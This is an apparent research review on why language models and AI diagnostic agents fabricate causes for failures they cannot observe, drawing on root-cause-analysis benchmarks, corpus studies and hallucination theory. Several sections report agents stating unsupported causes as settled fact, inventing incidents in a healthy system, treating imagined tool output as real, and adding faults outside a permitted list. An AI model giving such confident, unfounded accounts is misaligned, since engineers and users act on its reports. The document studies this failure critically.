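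These models are several generations old, and the percentages don't describe current assistants. The Gemma result is still useful because it shows an effect that a missing-file test could not have revealed. Gemma mostly avoided giving a wrong answer when it had nothing to read, but usually gave one when it had a few paragraphs on the right subject. An assistant that admits it has no log might also become more willing to name a cause after reading a log that doesn't identify one.

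### Asking small models to explain a rare failure

Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, asked models directly about an event whose cause they could not see. Three small open-weight models, Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, each called the same tool repeatedly, and the test program made randomly chosen calls return an invalid result. The chance of failure ranged from one in five to one in 10,000. Because the failures were random, nothing in the model's context could explain a particular one. Mao also instructed the models not to check the tool's output themselves.

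Mao varied when the models had to explain themselves. In the main condition, they had to respond immediately to every failure with a confidence score from 0 to 100, a justification and an explanation. Mao expected explanations to become longer and more confident as failures grew rarer and more surprising, and then to shrink once failures were too rare to stand out from noise.

The averages partly fit this pattern. Explanations were longest, averaging 28.4 words, when one call in 20 failed, and averaged between 17.4 and 19.0 words at the three lowest failure rates. Average confidence rose unevenly, from about 53 when one call in five failed to between 73 and 90 at the three lowest rates. But when Mao fitted a curve to the 210 individual failures, neither length nor confidence showed a statistically significant bend, and the fitted curves explained less than 1% of the variation.

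Even the rise in average confidence may come from the mix of readings in the average. At the three lowest failure rates, a run of 50 calls would almost never contain a failure, so Mao arranged for exactly one per run. In the main condition, each of these runs gave two confidence readings, one near the start, before any failure, and one at the failure. The early reading was always 100. Average confidence at the failure was 61.4, 48.5 and 50.2 at the three rates. Combined with the overall average that Mao reports, these figures imply a mean at the failure of about 53 for the rarest failures and 51 for the more common ones, so on that comparison rarity made hardly any difference.

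Confidence varied widely between the models Mao tested. When a tool failed, average confidence was about 87 for Qwen, 53 for Mistral and 17 for Llama. When the program stated outright that the tool had failed, Llama reported a confidence of zero every time. Asking for one explanation at the end of a batch of calls raised Qwen's average to 99.9 and Mistral's to 97.5, although the models had no more information about the cause than before. These numbers don't show whether the models were well calibrated because, as Mao points out, the models never made predictions that anyone could mark right or wrong.

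Word count is also a poor measure for this question. An honest answer such as "I don't know why this call failed, and nothing I can see would let me find out" is more than four times as long as a fabrication such as "The server was overloaded." Mao calls length a coarse proxy, and it can't show how many explanations named a cause without evidence. Even a count of those explanations, taken from three small models, would be weak evidence about the large models in commercial assistants.

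In a smaller but more informative part of the study, Mao read 72 replies to see whether the models treated the failure as unusual. Sometimes the program didn't announce the failure, and the models had to spot it from a wrong checksum (a number that shows whether data is intact) in the result. In two of its three replies under the main condition, Qwen described the wrong checksum accurately but concluded that nothing unusual had happened. Llama called the same kind of result unusual in two of its three replies. When the program announced the failure, all three models called it unusual in every reply. Three replies per model is a tiny sample, but Qwen's two mistaken replies show that a model can read the evidence correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

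### Why a missing file is an easy case

In most of the missing-input tests, the request mentions the missing input. If a user writes "I've attached the server log" and the context contains no log, the model can detect the problem by comparing the request with the context, without knowing anything about servers.

The question "Why did my upload fail at 3 p.m.?" contains no clue that anything is missing. To recognize that it can't answer, the model has to predict what evidence each possible cause would have left and notice that nothing in its context would distinguish between them. Models did badly at such predictions in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*.

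Fabrication can be even harder to detect when the user does attach a log. Suppose the tools work, and the log covers the right event and records a timeout at 3 p.m. The log supports a model's report that the timeout happened. If the model adds that heavy traffic caused the timeout, it has fabricated an explanation, because a faulty disk or a bad software update could have produced the same log entry. The missing-file tests would not catch this, because the file is present.

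A low score on these tests is more informative than a high one. A model that invents the contents of a missing file is unlikely to be careful about what a real file doesn't show, whereas asking for the file shows only that a model can notice an obvious gap. The results for gpt-5-thinking are consistent with this, since it improved hugely on missing images but only modestly on a broader set of unanswerable questions.

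Difficulty depends on more than how obvious the gap is, however. Mythos 5 always admitted that it didn't know the command for an unfamiliar program, which required recognising a gap in its own knowledge, but it failed 18% of the missing-reference prompts, where it only had to notice that something wasn't there. How a user phrases a request may matter as much as what the model lacks. The first test was an explicit request for an exact command, while many of the missing-reference prompts are worded as though everything were in place and the model could carry on.

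A closer test of causal explanation would delete only the log lines that distinguish one cause from another. It would also include the complete version of each log, so that a model could not do well by always declining to answer. The researchers would count two errors, naming a cause from the edited log and failing to name it from the complete one.

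## Diagnosing failures in computer systems

Research on root cause analysis comes close to such a test. Researchers build a small copy of an online service, break it in a way they have chosen, and ask an AI agent what went wrong. They already know the true cause, and they record every query the agent makes so they can check whether it had evidence for its answer.

### How a diagnosis test works

Large online services usually consist of many small programs, called microservices, that send requests to one another over a network. Online Boutique, a demonstration shop that appears in many of these tests, has 11. When one microservice fails, the errors often show up in another, such as the one that handles checkout.

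In fault injection, engineers deliberately break part of a system. They might overload a processor, slow down the network, or put a mistake in a configuration file. The system's telemetry then records the effects, such as a rising error rate, an error message in a program's log, or slow calls between programs.

One fault in Wang, Yu and colleagues' *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) is a stray underscore. The shop's shipping program is labelled "shippingservice", but the routing rule sends requests to programs labelled "shipping_service". No program has that label, so none receives the requests.

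An agent starts from a visible symptom, then repeatedly makes a query, reads the result, and forms or revises a hypothesis. Here it might first check which programs are receiving shipping requests and learn that none are. The program may have crashed, it may never have started, or the routing rule may be wrong. If the agent suspects the rule, it can look it up and find the label "shipping_service". It then needs to look up the running program's label too, because only comparing the two labels establishes the cause.

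In one recorded run, the agent skipped that last query and correctly reported a label mismatch, even though it had never seen the program's label.

That agent did not look for evidence that was available. An agent can also misread evidence it has found. In other cases the evidence is unavailable because the system never recorded it or has deleted it. The question can also contain a false premise. For example, a user might ask why shipping is down when it is working normally.

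### Accuracy and the catalogues of failure

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on a simplified version of the task, with ready-made alerts instead of raw telemetry. The models also received a map of the system or tools for exploring it. They either answered at once, alternated between reasoning and tool calls, or made a plan and followed it. The researchers ran 48,000 diagnoses of 300 faults in two test systems.

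The best model, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, correctly named both the component and the type of fault in its first answer for 31% of faults in the easier system and 3.5% in the harder one. Random guessing would have scored about 2% and 0.1%.

Newer models do much better. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 500 faults, and one running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right component 90.0% of the time. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 90 faults from eight public datasets. With simple set-ups that left the investigation to the model, three mid-priced models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, averaged between 65% and 77%. Neither study required models to identify the type of fault, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the 31%, but the improvement is too large for this difference to explain all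 of it.

Riddell and colleagues also catalogued 16 kinds of reasoning failure and used GPT-5 to label 3,073 of the runs. It found an average of 4.6 kinds per run when models answered at once, 4.8 when they planned first, and 5.1 when they alternated between reasoning and tools. The most common group consisted of citing alerts or logs that did not exist, relying on weak evidence, getting the order of events wrong, and claiming causal links the data did not support. Arithmetic errors were rare. The catalogue also includes treating imagined tool output as real, which matches what Transluce saw in o3.

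These figures overstate how readily the models would invent a cause on their own. The instructions required three likely causes every time, and Riddell and colleagues noticed that models often "reach" for a second or third when they had grounds for only one. A human engineer required to name three causes would also give some weak ones.

Lu and colleagues looked more closely at how agents handle evidence. They ran one agent design on Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, and read every run in which the agent blamed the wrong component. They sorted the failures into three groups: evidence the agent never gathered, evidence it misread, and reasoning not tied to any particular piece of evidence. A run can have several failures.

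| Failure | Family | Sonnet 4.6, 50 failed runs | Qwen 3.5 Plus, 104 failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparison with a healthy period | Never gathered | 26.0% | 51.9% |
| Silence or missing data read as good health | Misread | 30.0% | 44.2% |
| Telemetry read from the wrong side of a call | Misread | 86.0% | 61.5% |
| Early hypothesis kept despite conflicting evidence | Unsupported reasoning | 28.0% | 34.6% |
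| Cause invented outside the permitted list | Unsupported reasoning | 82.0% | 20.2% |

The last row is the closest to fabrication. The agents had a fixed list of conditions they could report, and in these runs they made up one that was not on it. The percentages cover only failed runs, and Sonnet failed half as often as Qwen. Across all 500 faults, Sonnet still invented a condition in about 8% of runs, compared with about 4% for Qwen, despite being the more accurate model. Lu and colleagues suggest that Sonnet is better at thinking of new lines of investigation and sometimes carries this too far.

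The true rates could be higher, because the researchers did not annotate the successful runs in this part of the study. They later found all the other failures on a second benchmark, but they left this one out of that comparison because its agents worked under different restrictions. The evidence for the gap between Sonnet and Qwen therefore comes from only one agent design and one test system.

### Evidence the agent did not seek

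To measure whether agents have grounds for their answers, Wang and colleagues injected 754 faults of 57 types into Online Boutique and TrainTicket, a demonstration booking site with 41 microservices. They saved the diagnostic tools' output for each fault so that every agent could investigate the same failure. They also listed the facts that connect each fault's symptom to its cause, allowing for different ways to establish those facts.

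GPT-5 named the right component and fault type in 68% of cases on each of two systems, Online Boutique and TrainTicket. It reached nearly half of these correct diagnoses without collecting all the necessary facts (33.1% of all Online Boutique cases and 29.4% of all TrainTicket cases).

A gap does not always mean that the agent guessed. Wang and colleagues read 100 such runs by GPT-5 and two other models. In 73, the agent had found a telling error message but had not traced it back to the faulty setting. Some error messages leave little doubt about the cause, so many of these diagnoses may have been sound inferences. In 22, the agent guessed while the evidence still fit more than one cause. In the remaining five, it had established the cause by a valid route that the researchers had not listed. If the same proportions held for GPT-5 alone, correct guesses would account for about 7% of its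 Online Boutique cases.

In one such run, the slowest requests to the shop's product catalogue went from about two milliseconds to four seconds. The agent reported that the program's code contained an artificial delay. This was true, as the code included a three-second pause, but the agent never opened the code. It had only seen that the program was slow, which a network delay or an inefficient loop could also have caused.

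The benchmark made such guesses easier because agents chose from a list of possible faults and could not express uncertainty in their final answer. An agent that guessed "artificial delay" might have told a human engineer that it was only a suspicion.

Investigating for longer doesn't necessarily help. Qwen3-8B, the smallest model in the study, took almost 16 steps per case on Online Boutique, about three times as many as GPT-5. But 45% of Qwen3-8B's queries repeated earlier ones, and it collected all the necessary facts in only 19% of cases.

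It matters more whether the agent makes the query that would distinguish the possible causes. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a disk fault on a storage machine slowed down a whole shop. The agent blamed the advertising service, which was producing a lot of errors. A comparison with a healthy period would have shown that this service always produces a lot of errors, but the agent never made that comparison or examined the storage machines.

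Sometimes the software around the model is at fault. Many published diagnostic agents follow a procedure their designers wrote in advance. Bi and colleagues describe one that reads the logs only if the procedure it has selected includes a step for doing so. The five published agents they tested averaged between 16% and 53%, well below simple set-ups running on the same models.

An agent that gives a wrong answer may have overlooked evidence or had none to find. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) separates the two cases by giving an agent the true cause and having it look for a chain of evidence in the telemetry that links the cause to the symptom. If it can build one, the original agent missed evidence that was there. This is a generous test of whether the evidence could be found, since a chain that is easy to follow when the cause is known may be very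 hard to find otherwise.

### Evidence the agent misread

A crashed program writes no logs, so silence can be the best clue to a failure. Wang and colleagues found that agents sometimes treated a failed component's missing logs as no evidence and moved on. Their examples are illustrative, and they give no rate. Lu and colleagues found a similar mistake, treating silence as a sign of health, in 30.0% of Sonnet's failed runs and 44.2% of Qwen's. Claude made the same mistake with the hanging requests in the software release described earlier.

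A log query can return nothing because the program crashed, because it had nothing to report, or because the query specified the wrong time or the wrong name. To interpret an empty result, the agent has to know what a healthy program would have written in that period. It can often find out by running the same query for an earlier hour.

Agents can also mistake the effects of their own actions for symptoms. Wang and colleagues describe agents that tested a connection using the wrong port number (the number that tells a computer which program a message is for). The connection would have failed even on a healthy system, but the agents counted the failure as part of the incident.

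Fixing on an early clue makes any of these mistakes harder to correct. In about a third of the failed runs that Lu and colleagues read, the agent settled on a hypothesis and kept it after finding evidence against it. Riddell and colleagues found that this tendency was among the strongest predictors of a wrong answer, and that their models were at least 45% less likely to be right when they showed it. This is a correlation, and hard cases may cause both the fixation and the wrong answer, but the two studies link fixation to failure in different models and test systems.

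An agent can name the right faulty component and still be wrong about how the failure spread. Lu and colleagues asked agents to describe how each failure had spread from one service to the next, and compared the links they claimed with the true ones. Both missing and false links lowered the score, which ran from 0 to 1. Among correct diagnoses, no agent averaged more than 0.67. Sonnet found the faulty component more often than Qwen did, but when both were right, its account of the spread was hardly any better. An engineer who confirms the named cause might reasonably trust the whole account, including links the agent never checked.

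### Evidence that is unavailable

Most of these benchmarks leave out faults that can't be diagnosed from the available evidence, which are the most relevant to unobserved causes. Bi and colleagues screened 542 candidate cases and excluded 56 because neither an automatic check nor a judge model could find any sign of the fault in the telemetry. Wang and colleagues kept only cases in which an agent could observe every necessary fact. These exclusions make sense for measuring diagnostic skill, but they mean that even a perfect score wouldn't show whether an agent admits when it can't tell what caused a fault.

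*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tests whether a model can identify the step where a mistake began. Its cases are automated workflows in which several components work together to update a record, such as a customer's order. One component passes on a reference to the wrong record. The later steps work correctly but use that reference, and a final check finds that the wrong record has changed.

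The researchers created these failures in pairs. The two failures in a pair have the same symptom and outcome, but the mistake begins at a different component in each. The researchers then hid the fields that showed which reference each component had chosen, so the model read exactly the same text in both cases. A model that blames the same component both times will be right in at most one case, and it has no more evidence for the right answer than for the wrong one.

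Zhu and Pu instructed five leading models to name the origin of a failure only if the evidence supported a single one. The share of unsupported answers fell by between 12.5 and 48.6 percentage points for three of the models, but the other two still named an origin in every case. The problem was not hidden in a long document or behind a difficult tool, yet these two models did not treat the lack of distinguishing evidence as a reason to withhold an answer.

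In the same study, models given full records found the step where the failure began in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases. When the records contained only what fits the general-purpose fields of OpenTelemetry, a widely used telemetry standard, the models still detected almost every failure, but none found the step where it began more than 0.5% of the time. Ordinary monitoring may therefore show an agent that something failed but give it almost no evidence of why. The workflows were artificial and all the faults were of one general kind, so the drop in accuracy could be smaller for other failures.

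Written incident reports can leave out the cause too. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can infer causes from such reports. In one example, a file upload failed because of a configuration change in a load balancer, the system that distributes traffic among servers. The model attributed the failure to a problem with a "backend service, API, or database", an explanation that would fit almost any failed upload.

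That answer still scored well because the automatic scoring counted words it shared with the true explanation, such as "file upload" and "users". Most of those words described the symptom. A benchmark that grades this way can reward a model for restating the question and adding a plausible cause.

### An incident that had not happened

A user may ask about a failure that never happened. Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *Causely*, tested agents on a broken system and on a working one. For the second test, they ran a demonstration shop of 24 microservices with no faults. They told each agent that the checkout service was producing a high number of errors and asked, "What's the root cause?" The right answer was that there was no incident.

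OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-5.4 mini, searched the checkout logs and found some refused connections. It traced them to a restart of the product catalogue and presented the restart as the cause of the incident. The restart had happened 74 minutes earlier, and the shop had long since recovered.

The restart and the refused connections in this explanation were real, and the restart may well have caused the refusals. Codex's mistake was connecting these events to errors that the user said were happening now. It could have reported that the only errors it could find were more than an hour old, and asked when the alert had fired. That would have corrected the false premise and suggested a possible reason for it.

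Another agent, HolmesGPT running on Claude Sonnet, tried to test the connection to the checkout service. The test failed because the agent's environment didn't have the necessary program installed. The agent concluded that checkout was not responding and described the damage to other services. As with the wrong port number, it had mistaken a problem with its own tools for a problem with the system.

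These examples are useful, but they are weak evidence of how often agents invent incidents, because each agent answered only three questions about the healthy shop. Codex and HolmesGPT (on Sonnet) each invented an incident in two of the three, which the study reports as a rate of 67%. The other two agents, Claude Code and HolmesGPT (on Gemini), invented none.

The study also has a commercial purpose. All five authors work for Causely, which sells software that builds a model of a company's systems for agents to consult instead of raw telemetry. With access to this software, HolmesGPT on Sonnet stopped inventing incidents, and Codex invented them on one of three questions instead of two.

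Dalal and colleagues argue that raw telemetry never shows an agent that nothing is wrong, so the agent keeps searching until some pattern looks like an incident. This is plausible for Codex, but their own results count against it as a general explanation. Claude Code searched the healthy shop for nearly six minutes per question, almost four times as long as it spent on the broken one, and still correctly concluded that there was no incident.

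### Which errors are fabrications, and whether guessing is useful

Each of the four errors can lead to a fabricated explanation. What matters is the claim the agent ends up making.

When the evidence is unavailable, any definite answer is a fabrication, even if it turns out to be true. A definite answer is also a fabrication when the agent has accepted a false premise, because an incident that did not happen has no cause. An agent that has not looked for the evidence fabricates only if it presents its guess as settled. For the shipping fault, "The labels probably don't match" would have been a fair report.

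Misreading evidence is a less clear case of fabrication. An agent that concludes from a failed connection test that a service is down has something it regards as evidence, and a careful engineer could make the same mistake. The explanation still counts as fabrication, because the test could have failed for other reasons. But telling such an agent to say when the cause is unknown may help little, because it treats the cause as known. It needs to check what the result means, for example by running the same test on a service known to work.

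Engineers also guess when they troubleshoot, and they should, because even a hypothesis that may be wrong gives them something to check next. In Riddell and colleagues' easier system, the best model's first answer named the right component 36% of the time, but one of its three answers did so 52% of the time. An engineer would be better off with that list of three possibilities than with nothing. These studies compare agents only with one another, so they don't show that agents guess more often than engineers working on the same faults.

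A model's guess about a failure helps only if the engineer can tell that it is a guess. An engineer who reads "the labels may not match" will check the labels, but one who reads "the outage was caused by a restart" may stop investigating or spend time making restarts safer, even if a restart wasn't the cause.

*Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes agents that make this distinction in their reports. They diagnose failed overnight tests at Westermo, which makes industrial networking equipment. Each report gives the most likely cause, a confidence level, the supporting log entries, the assumptions the agent did not verify, and the information it lacked. The list of unverified assumptions is more useful than the confidence level, which is uncalibrated, because an engineer can see from it what to check. For the shipping fault, the list would need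 only one entry, the label on the running program.

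## How learning from text favours a stated cause over an admission of ignorance

The tests show that models often name a cause without evidence, but they don't show why. One suspected reason is pretraining. If people mostly write about failures they have managed to explain, a model trained on their writing will learn to explain failures whether or not it has evidence.

### Predicting the next word

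During pretraining, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model to make the token that does come next more probable. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the penalty is 0.69 for a token given a probability of 50% and 4.6 for one given 1%. Pretraining reduces the average penalty, called the cross-entropy loss, over a very large body of text.

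The training loss doesn't depend on whether the model has evidence for what it predicts. Suppose a training document contains the sentence "The upload failed because the login had expired." The engineer who wrote it may have spent an hour reading logs first, but the document contains only the conclusion. The model's loss is lower if it predicts a definite cause after "because" than if it predicts "of something I couldn't identify". From many such documents, the model learns to write conclusions without the evidence the writers had.

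When the trained model answers a question, software repeatedly picks a token according to the model's probabilities and adds it to the text. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* argues that when a model cannot recall a fact, an authoritative answer is still a more probable continuation than "I don't know", especially if admissions of ignorance are rare in the training data.

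### Who writes about failures

People plausibly write few admissions of ignorance, because someone who has traced a fault has something to publish, while someone who can't answer a stranger's question usually moves on without replying. This remains a hypothesis, because the corpus studies described below count words that express doubt or certainty, not accounts of a failure that leave the cause undetermined.

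When Verica launched a public database of software incident reports in 2021, it announced that only a quarter of the reports identified a root cause. This counts against the hypothesis because it suggests that published accounts of failures are less conclusive than one might assume. The other reports didn't necessarily admit ignorance, though, since a report can name an immediate cause, such as a crashed server, without tracing the original fault.

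Help forums are another complication, because people answering questions there seem to hedge more than people asking them. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, counted a few phrases in the Pile, a large collection of training text, using the section drawn from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, many of them technical. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appeared 436 times per million words in answers and 222 times in questions. "I'm sure" and "It must be" were more common in questions, at 280 times per million words, than in answers, at 104. People who answer on these sites usually can't see the asker's computer, and neither can a model asked about a failed upload. A model that had learned only from their answers might hedge quite often.

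But the phrases don't always express doubt. Zhou and colleagues read a sample and found that people often used "I think" to give instructions politely, as in "I think this should work for you". And 436 uses per million words is only about one in every 2,300 words.

Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, found that expressions of certainty and doubt varied between news, books, scientific papers and Reddit comments. Phrases that were common in these collections also tended to be common in commercial models' answers, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53. This is weak evidence that models copy the conventions of their training text. The researchers could not check whether the models had trained on those collections, and a phrase that is common in English will probably be common in both places anyway.

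Ulmer and colleagues also examined four sets of example answers of the kind developers use in post-training. In three of them, phrases that strengthen a claim outnumbered phrases that weaken it, although many of the phrases were ambiguous. Models continue to learn from text after pretraining, and this later text may sound even more certain than the pretraining text.

### When "I don't know" is a figure of speech

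A model may read many admissions of ignorance and still not learn when to make them. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, with no post-training. They asked it questions and counted phrases such as "not known" and "never heard of".

The model used phrases professing ignorance in 8.3% of its replies to familiar kinds of question and 3.5% of its replies to unfamiliar ones, such as questions about modern technology. If it had used them to report ignorance, they would have been more common in replies to unfamiliar questions. The researchers attribute the pattern to the old texts, in which officials often begin an answer with "This foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed, confident reply. The model had learned to use the phrases as a courtesy, in the kinds of reply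 where they usually appear.

The model distinguished real historical events from invented ones to some extent. Its perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability, was 2.39 times as high for invented events as for real ones. But this difference had no visible effect on what it wrote. When given an opening in which the explorer Zhang Qian returns from India and presents the art of flight, it continued, "The Emperor was greatly pleased."

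Chen and colleagues repeated the test on older English and Japanese models, also without post-training. GPT-2, a family of English models from OpenAI, expressed doubt in roughly 4% of replies whether or not the question was familiar. The Japanese models, trained partly on Wikipedia, almost never expressed doubt. The researchers conclude that saying "I don't know" at the right time requires explicit training.

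That conclusion goes further than the data. The Chinese figures come from seven snapshots of a single training run, and the researchers call that difference only suggestive. The largest GPT-2 model expressed doubt more often on unfamiliar questions (4.7% against 2.7%), and a test with 30 questions could easily miss a real effect of that size. All the models are tiny by current standards, and a larger one could learn a subtler pattern, for example that forum users tend to ask for a log when nobody has posted one. Still, the experiment shows that the words "I don't know" can follow a writing convention unrelated to what the model knows.

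### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how copying such conventions would affect explanations. Suppose that in 95% of the failure reports in the training text, the writer names a cause, and in the other 5% the writer admits not knowing it. Of the named causes, 50% are dropped connections, 30% are oversized files and 20% are expired logins. Suppose also that real failures have these causes in the same proportions.

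If 10,000 users ask a model why their uploads failed, and it has no evidence about any of the failures, its responses will reproduce the proportions of different answers in its training text.

| Reply | Times given | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The connection dropped | 4,750 | 2,375 | 2,375 |
| The file was too large | 2,850 | 855 | 1,995 |
| The login had expired | 1,900 | 380 | 1,520 |
| I don't know | 500 | – | – |
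| Total | 10,000 | 3,610 | 5,890 |

The model admits ignorance 5% of the time, gives a correct explanation about 36% of the time, and confidently gives a wrong one about 59% of the time. All 9,500 definite answers are fabricated, including the 3,610 that happen to be correct.

Yet in one sense this model is perfectly calibrated. When it names a cause, it has a 50% chance of naming a dropped connection, and dropped connections cause 50% of failures. Its probabilities for the other two causes also match how often they occur. But the user sees only one sentence sampled from those probabilities, "Your upload failed because the login had expired", which doesn't show that the model gave this cause a probability of about one in five.

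A user would see the uncertainty only by asking the question repeatedly. If they asked it in two separate conversations, the model would name the same cause in both only about a third of the time.

More admissions of ignorance in the training text would only partly help. If 40% of the reports gave the cause as unknown, the share of confidently wrong answers would fall from 59% to 37%. But the model would still abstain at random, and might do so just as often when given a log that showed the cause. To learn when to abstain, it would need training text in which writers admit ignorance when the evidence is missing from the page and name a cause when it is there. The model learns the opposite from the engineer's one-sentence report, which names a cause with no evidence on the page.

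### Why fitting the text produces errors

The worked example assumes that the model copies proportions. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that a model that fits its training text well will make certain kinds of errors, even if the text contains none. Their proof compares the task of writing a valid statement with that of judging whether a given statement is valid.

For the judging task, imagine a pile of statements. Half come from the training text and are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can sort this pile. It labels a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above a certain threshold, and an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that sorts badly must also write badly:

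err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

The symbols have the following meanings:

- err is the probability that the model produces an error when it writes.
- err_iiv is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly ("iiv" is short for "Is it valid?").
- |V| is the number of plausible statements that are valid, and |E| is the number that are errors. The sorting threshold is 1/|E|.
- δ measures miscalibration. It compares how often statements above the threshold occur in the model's own writing with how often they occur in the training text, and takes the difference.

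The proof starts from the two ways the model can sort statements wrongly. It may give an error a probability above the threshold, in which case it will sometimes write that error. Or it may give valid statements too little probability, in which case the missing probability has to go elsewhere. Other valid statements below the threshold can absorb at most |V|/|E| in total, miscalibration can account for δ, and the rest goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half the pile.

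A model that sorts 10% of the pile wrongly will produce errors at least about 20% of the time if δ is small and there are far more ways to be wrong than right. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining. If statements above the threshold were too common or too rare in the model's writing, scaling their probabilities down or up would reduce the cross-entropy loss, so training should already have made that change. This fits OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, where GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training.

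Some facts are impossible to sort because they follow no pattern. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help with the next person's. For such facts, the error rate depends on how many are missing from the model's training data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, estimates this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. A naturalist can use the species seen only once so far to estimate the chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species. If those species make up 20% of all sightings, the chance is about 20%. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass. According to *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, the 2023 result implies that, under its assumptions, a calibrated model hallucinates at a rate roughly equal to the missing mass.

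Kalai and colleagues extended the result to cover questions and "I don't know" answers. They define the singleton rate, sr, as the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. In their model of patternless facts, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2 / |E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Here |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and N is the number of training examples. Suppose there are 100 million examples about birthdays, and 20% are singletons. Each birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is about half a percentage point and the third about one and a half. A perfectly calibrated model would then get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. This bound is close to the best possible, because the researchers also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is barely higher than the singleton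 rate.

### From unseen facts to unobserved causes

The cause of an upload that failed this afternoon appears in no training text. If each failure counts as a separate question, as each person's birthday does, then nearly every failure in the training text appears only once, and nearly every failure a user asks about is new. A model that named causes as often as its training text does would be right only by luck. This argument extends the theorem beyond what it proves, and the fit is imperfect.

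The bound is harder to apply to causes than to birthdays. Dropped connections are common and some faults are rare, so a model can learn which guess is best. There may also be few possible causes. If every report in the worked example described a different failure, the singleton rate would be 95%. But with three possible causes, each question has only two wrong answers, so the second term in the bound is 2/2 = 1. The bound then falls below zero and guarantees no minimum error rate. The 59% error rate comes from the direct calculation, not from the theorem. In practice a model can write many more than two wrong explanations, since it can add details such as heavy afternoon traffic, which would strengthen the bound.

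A deeper difficulty is that the theorem treats an answer as right or wrong based on the question alone. Two users can ask the same question, "Why did my upload fail at 3 p.m.?", when one has an expired login and the other has lost the connection. The reply "Your login expired" would then be true for the first user and false for the second. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition excludes errors that depend on such hidden context, and they suggest extending the theory to cover them.

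The theorem also does not show that fabrication is unavoidable, since a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful model that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise abstains. The theorem implies only that both models fit the training text badly. In the worked example, a model that always abstained would write "I don't know" 20 times as often as the reports do, so δ would be large. Calibration in this sense means matching the text, which may be the wrong goal when the cause is unobserved.

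Post-training could therefore remove the behaviour in principle. Kalai and colleagues attribute its survival largely to grading that rewards guesses.

### Weighing explanations or imitating them

In philosophy, inference to the best explanation is a more demanding process than copying an explanation from text. Gilbert Harman introduced the term in 1965 for accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than any rival. According to *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of such reasoning in language models, Peter Lipton later divided the process into two stages. A reasoner first generates a few plausible candidates and then selects the best. For example, if a laptop is missing and there are footprints by the window, a burglar may have taken it, or a friend may have borrowed it and climbed out. A broken lock would make the burglar the better explanation.

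Some philosophers see the selection stage as an informal version of Bayes' theorem, which says that the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the evidence is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. In the worked example, the prior probabilities are 50% for a dropped connection, 30% for an oversized file and 20% for an expired login. Each cause is equally certain to make an upload fail, so knowing only that the upload failed leaves these probabilities unchanged. If the progress bar never moved, and a dropped connection can only stop an upload part-way, the probability of a dropped connection falls to zero, while the oversized file rises to 60% and the expired login to 40%. Without an observation like this, the selection stage has no evidence to distinguish the causes.

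*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* argues that models reproduce the form of abduction, the philosopher Charles Peirce's word for reasoning from an effect to a possible cause, without weighing the possible causes. In its example, a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The imagined reply offers a weak battery and thickened oil, then concludes, "Based on your description, the battery is the most likely explanation". The user mentioned only the cold, which fits both causes, so the conclusion presents general knowledge as a finding about this car. The paper calls the tendency to explain when no explanation is justified "over-abduction".

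Chacón Sartori gives an example from compiler optimisation, in which a model proposed speeding up a program by reducing cache misses, which occur when the processor has to wait for data from slower memory. The program got slightly faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%. Fewer cache misses are a standard explanation for a faster program, and the model gave that explanation although the measurements did not support it.

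One objection is that models also do well on problems they cannot have copied. The paper on reasoning answers that a model may have seen many similar problems, and that small changes to a puzzle can make it fail. Much of the paper's evidence comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. Its answer is also hard to apply to the diagnostic tests with injected faults, where an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually found the right component. No document could have told the agent which component the researchers had broken, so it had to use the telemetry, even if it had learned how to do so from text.

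Chacón Sartori's results are also evidence against the view that models only imitate explanations from their training text. The model's stated causes matched the measurements 41% of the time in the compiler task and 90% of the time in the tuning task, where more of the mechanism was visible. The tasks differ in other ways, so visibility may not fully explain the gap, but a model that only recited familiar explanations would not be expected to match the measurements so closely. Chacón Sartori suggests that what a model learned in training dominates its explanation when the evidence is weak, but that strong evidence overrides it.

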